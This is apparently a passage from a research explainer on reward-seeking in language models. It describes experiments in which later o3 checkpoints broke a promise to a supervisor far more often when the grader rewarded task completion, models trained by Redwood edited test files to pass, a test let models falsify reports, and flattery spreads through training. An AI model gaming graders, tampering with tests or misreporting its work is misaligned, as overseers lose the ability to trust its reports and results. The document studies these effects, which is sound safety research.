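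2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how far their behavior differs in the direction of the grader's preference.

The documents need to describe a grader and users whose preferences conflict. A model told only that the grader rewards a certain coding style might adopt that style because it assumes users like it too. The documents also never show an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model can't copy that behavior from them.

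Most of the tests used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies, where the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) and p is the share of solutions with a feature. This makes changes comparable even when a feature is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, except that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

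They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the alternatives. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to documents in general.

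The clearest result was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as in the 87% condition. Most of its change therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

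Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On short programming problems, the gpt-oss-120b version shifted toward the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The Kimi K2.5 version shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than test editing.

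This evidence is limited. The rise over training comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, which makes a negative result hard to interpret. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Either the effect depends on how a developer trains the model, or the documents didn't work as well on Olmo.

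The o3 results fit the explanation that training on a grader's score teaches a model to attend to the grader, but the study did not vary the boundary. The comparison with Redwood's models comes closer to testing this, since it shows that a whole course of training increased reward-seeking, but it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the test files being editable. One could find out by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with editable tests and one with protected tests, and comparing their reward-seeking.

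### Why a trait spreads during training

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody meant to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where training only changes how common each response is, the equation reads

change in a trait's share = Cov(w, z) / average w.

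Here z is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, w is how strongly training favors that response, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Suppose half of a model's programs contain long comments, and those programs pass their tests 60% of the time, while the others pass 40% of the time. If w is the pass rate, the covariance is 0.05 and the average of w is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.1, so the share of programs with long comments rises by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%. The tests don't check for comments, and the comments may not help the programs pass. When Soubki and colleagues applied their version to language models, its estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

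The covariance also includes every way a trait affects the reward. Flattery spreads if flattered users give better ratings, and tampering spreads if it changes what the grading code returns. If a developer removes users' ratings from the reward, flattery no longer raises the reward through them, but it could still spread if it occurs alongside another trait that does raise the reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested it on several reinforcement-learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

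If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 useful updates. A habit that helps with all ten can get 1,000, but only if practice on one task carries over to the others. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, includes this transfer for both the tendency to reason about the grader and skill at it.

The prediction casts doubt on a standard remedy for models that have learned the wrong goal. Developers usually add more varied training tasks, so that pursuing the wrong goal fails on some of them. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards does well on every task. If the prediction is right, added variety could even strengthen reward-seeking.

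But doing what the developers intended also works across tasks, as long as the graders reward it. In *Physics of RL*, a model can in principle reach perfect performance with or without reasoning about its grader. So a variety of tasks doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over following the developers' intentions. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, and it may also have one where thinking about the grader is a faster way to learn what works.
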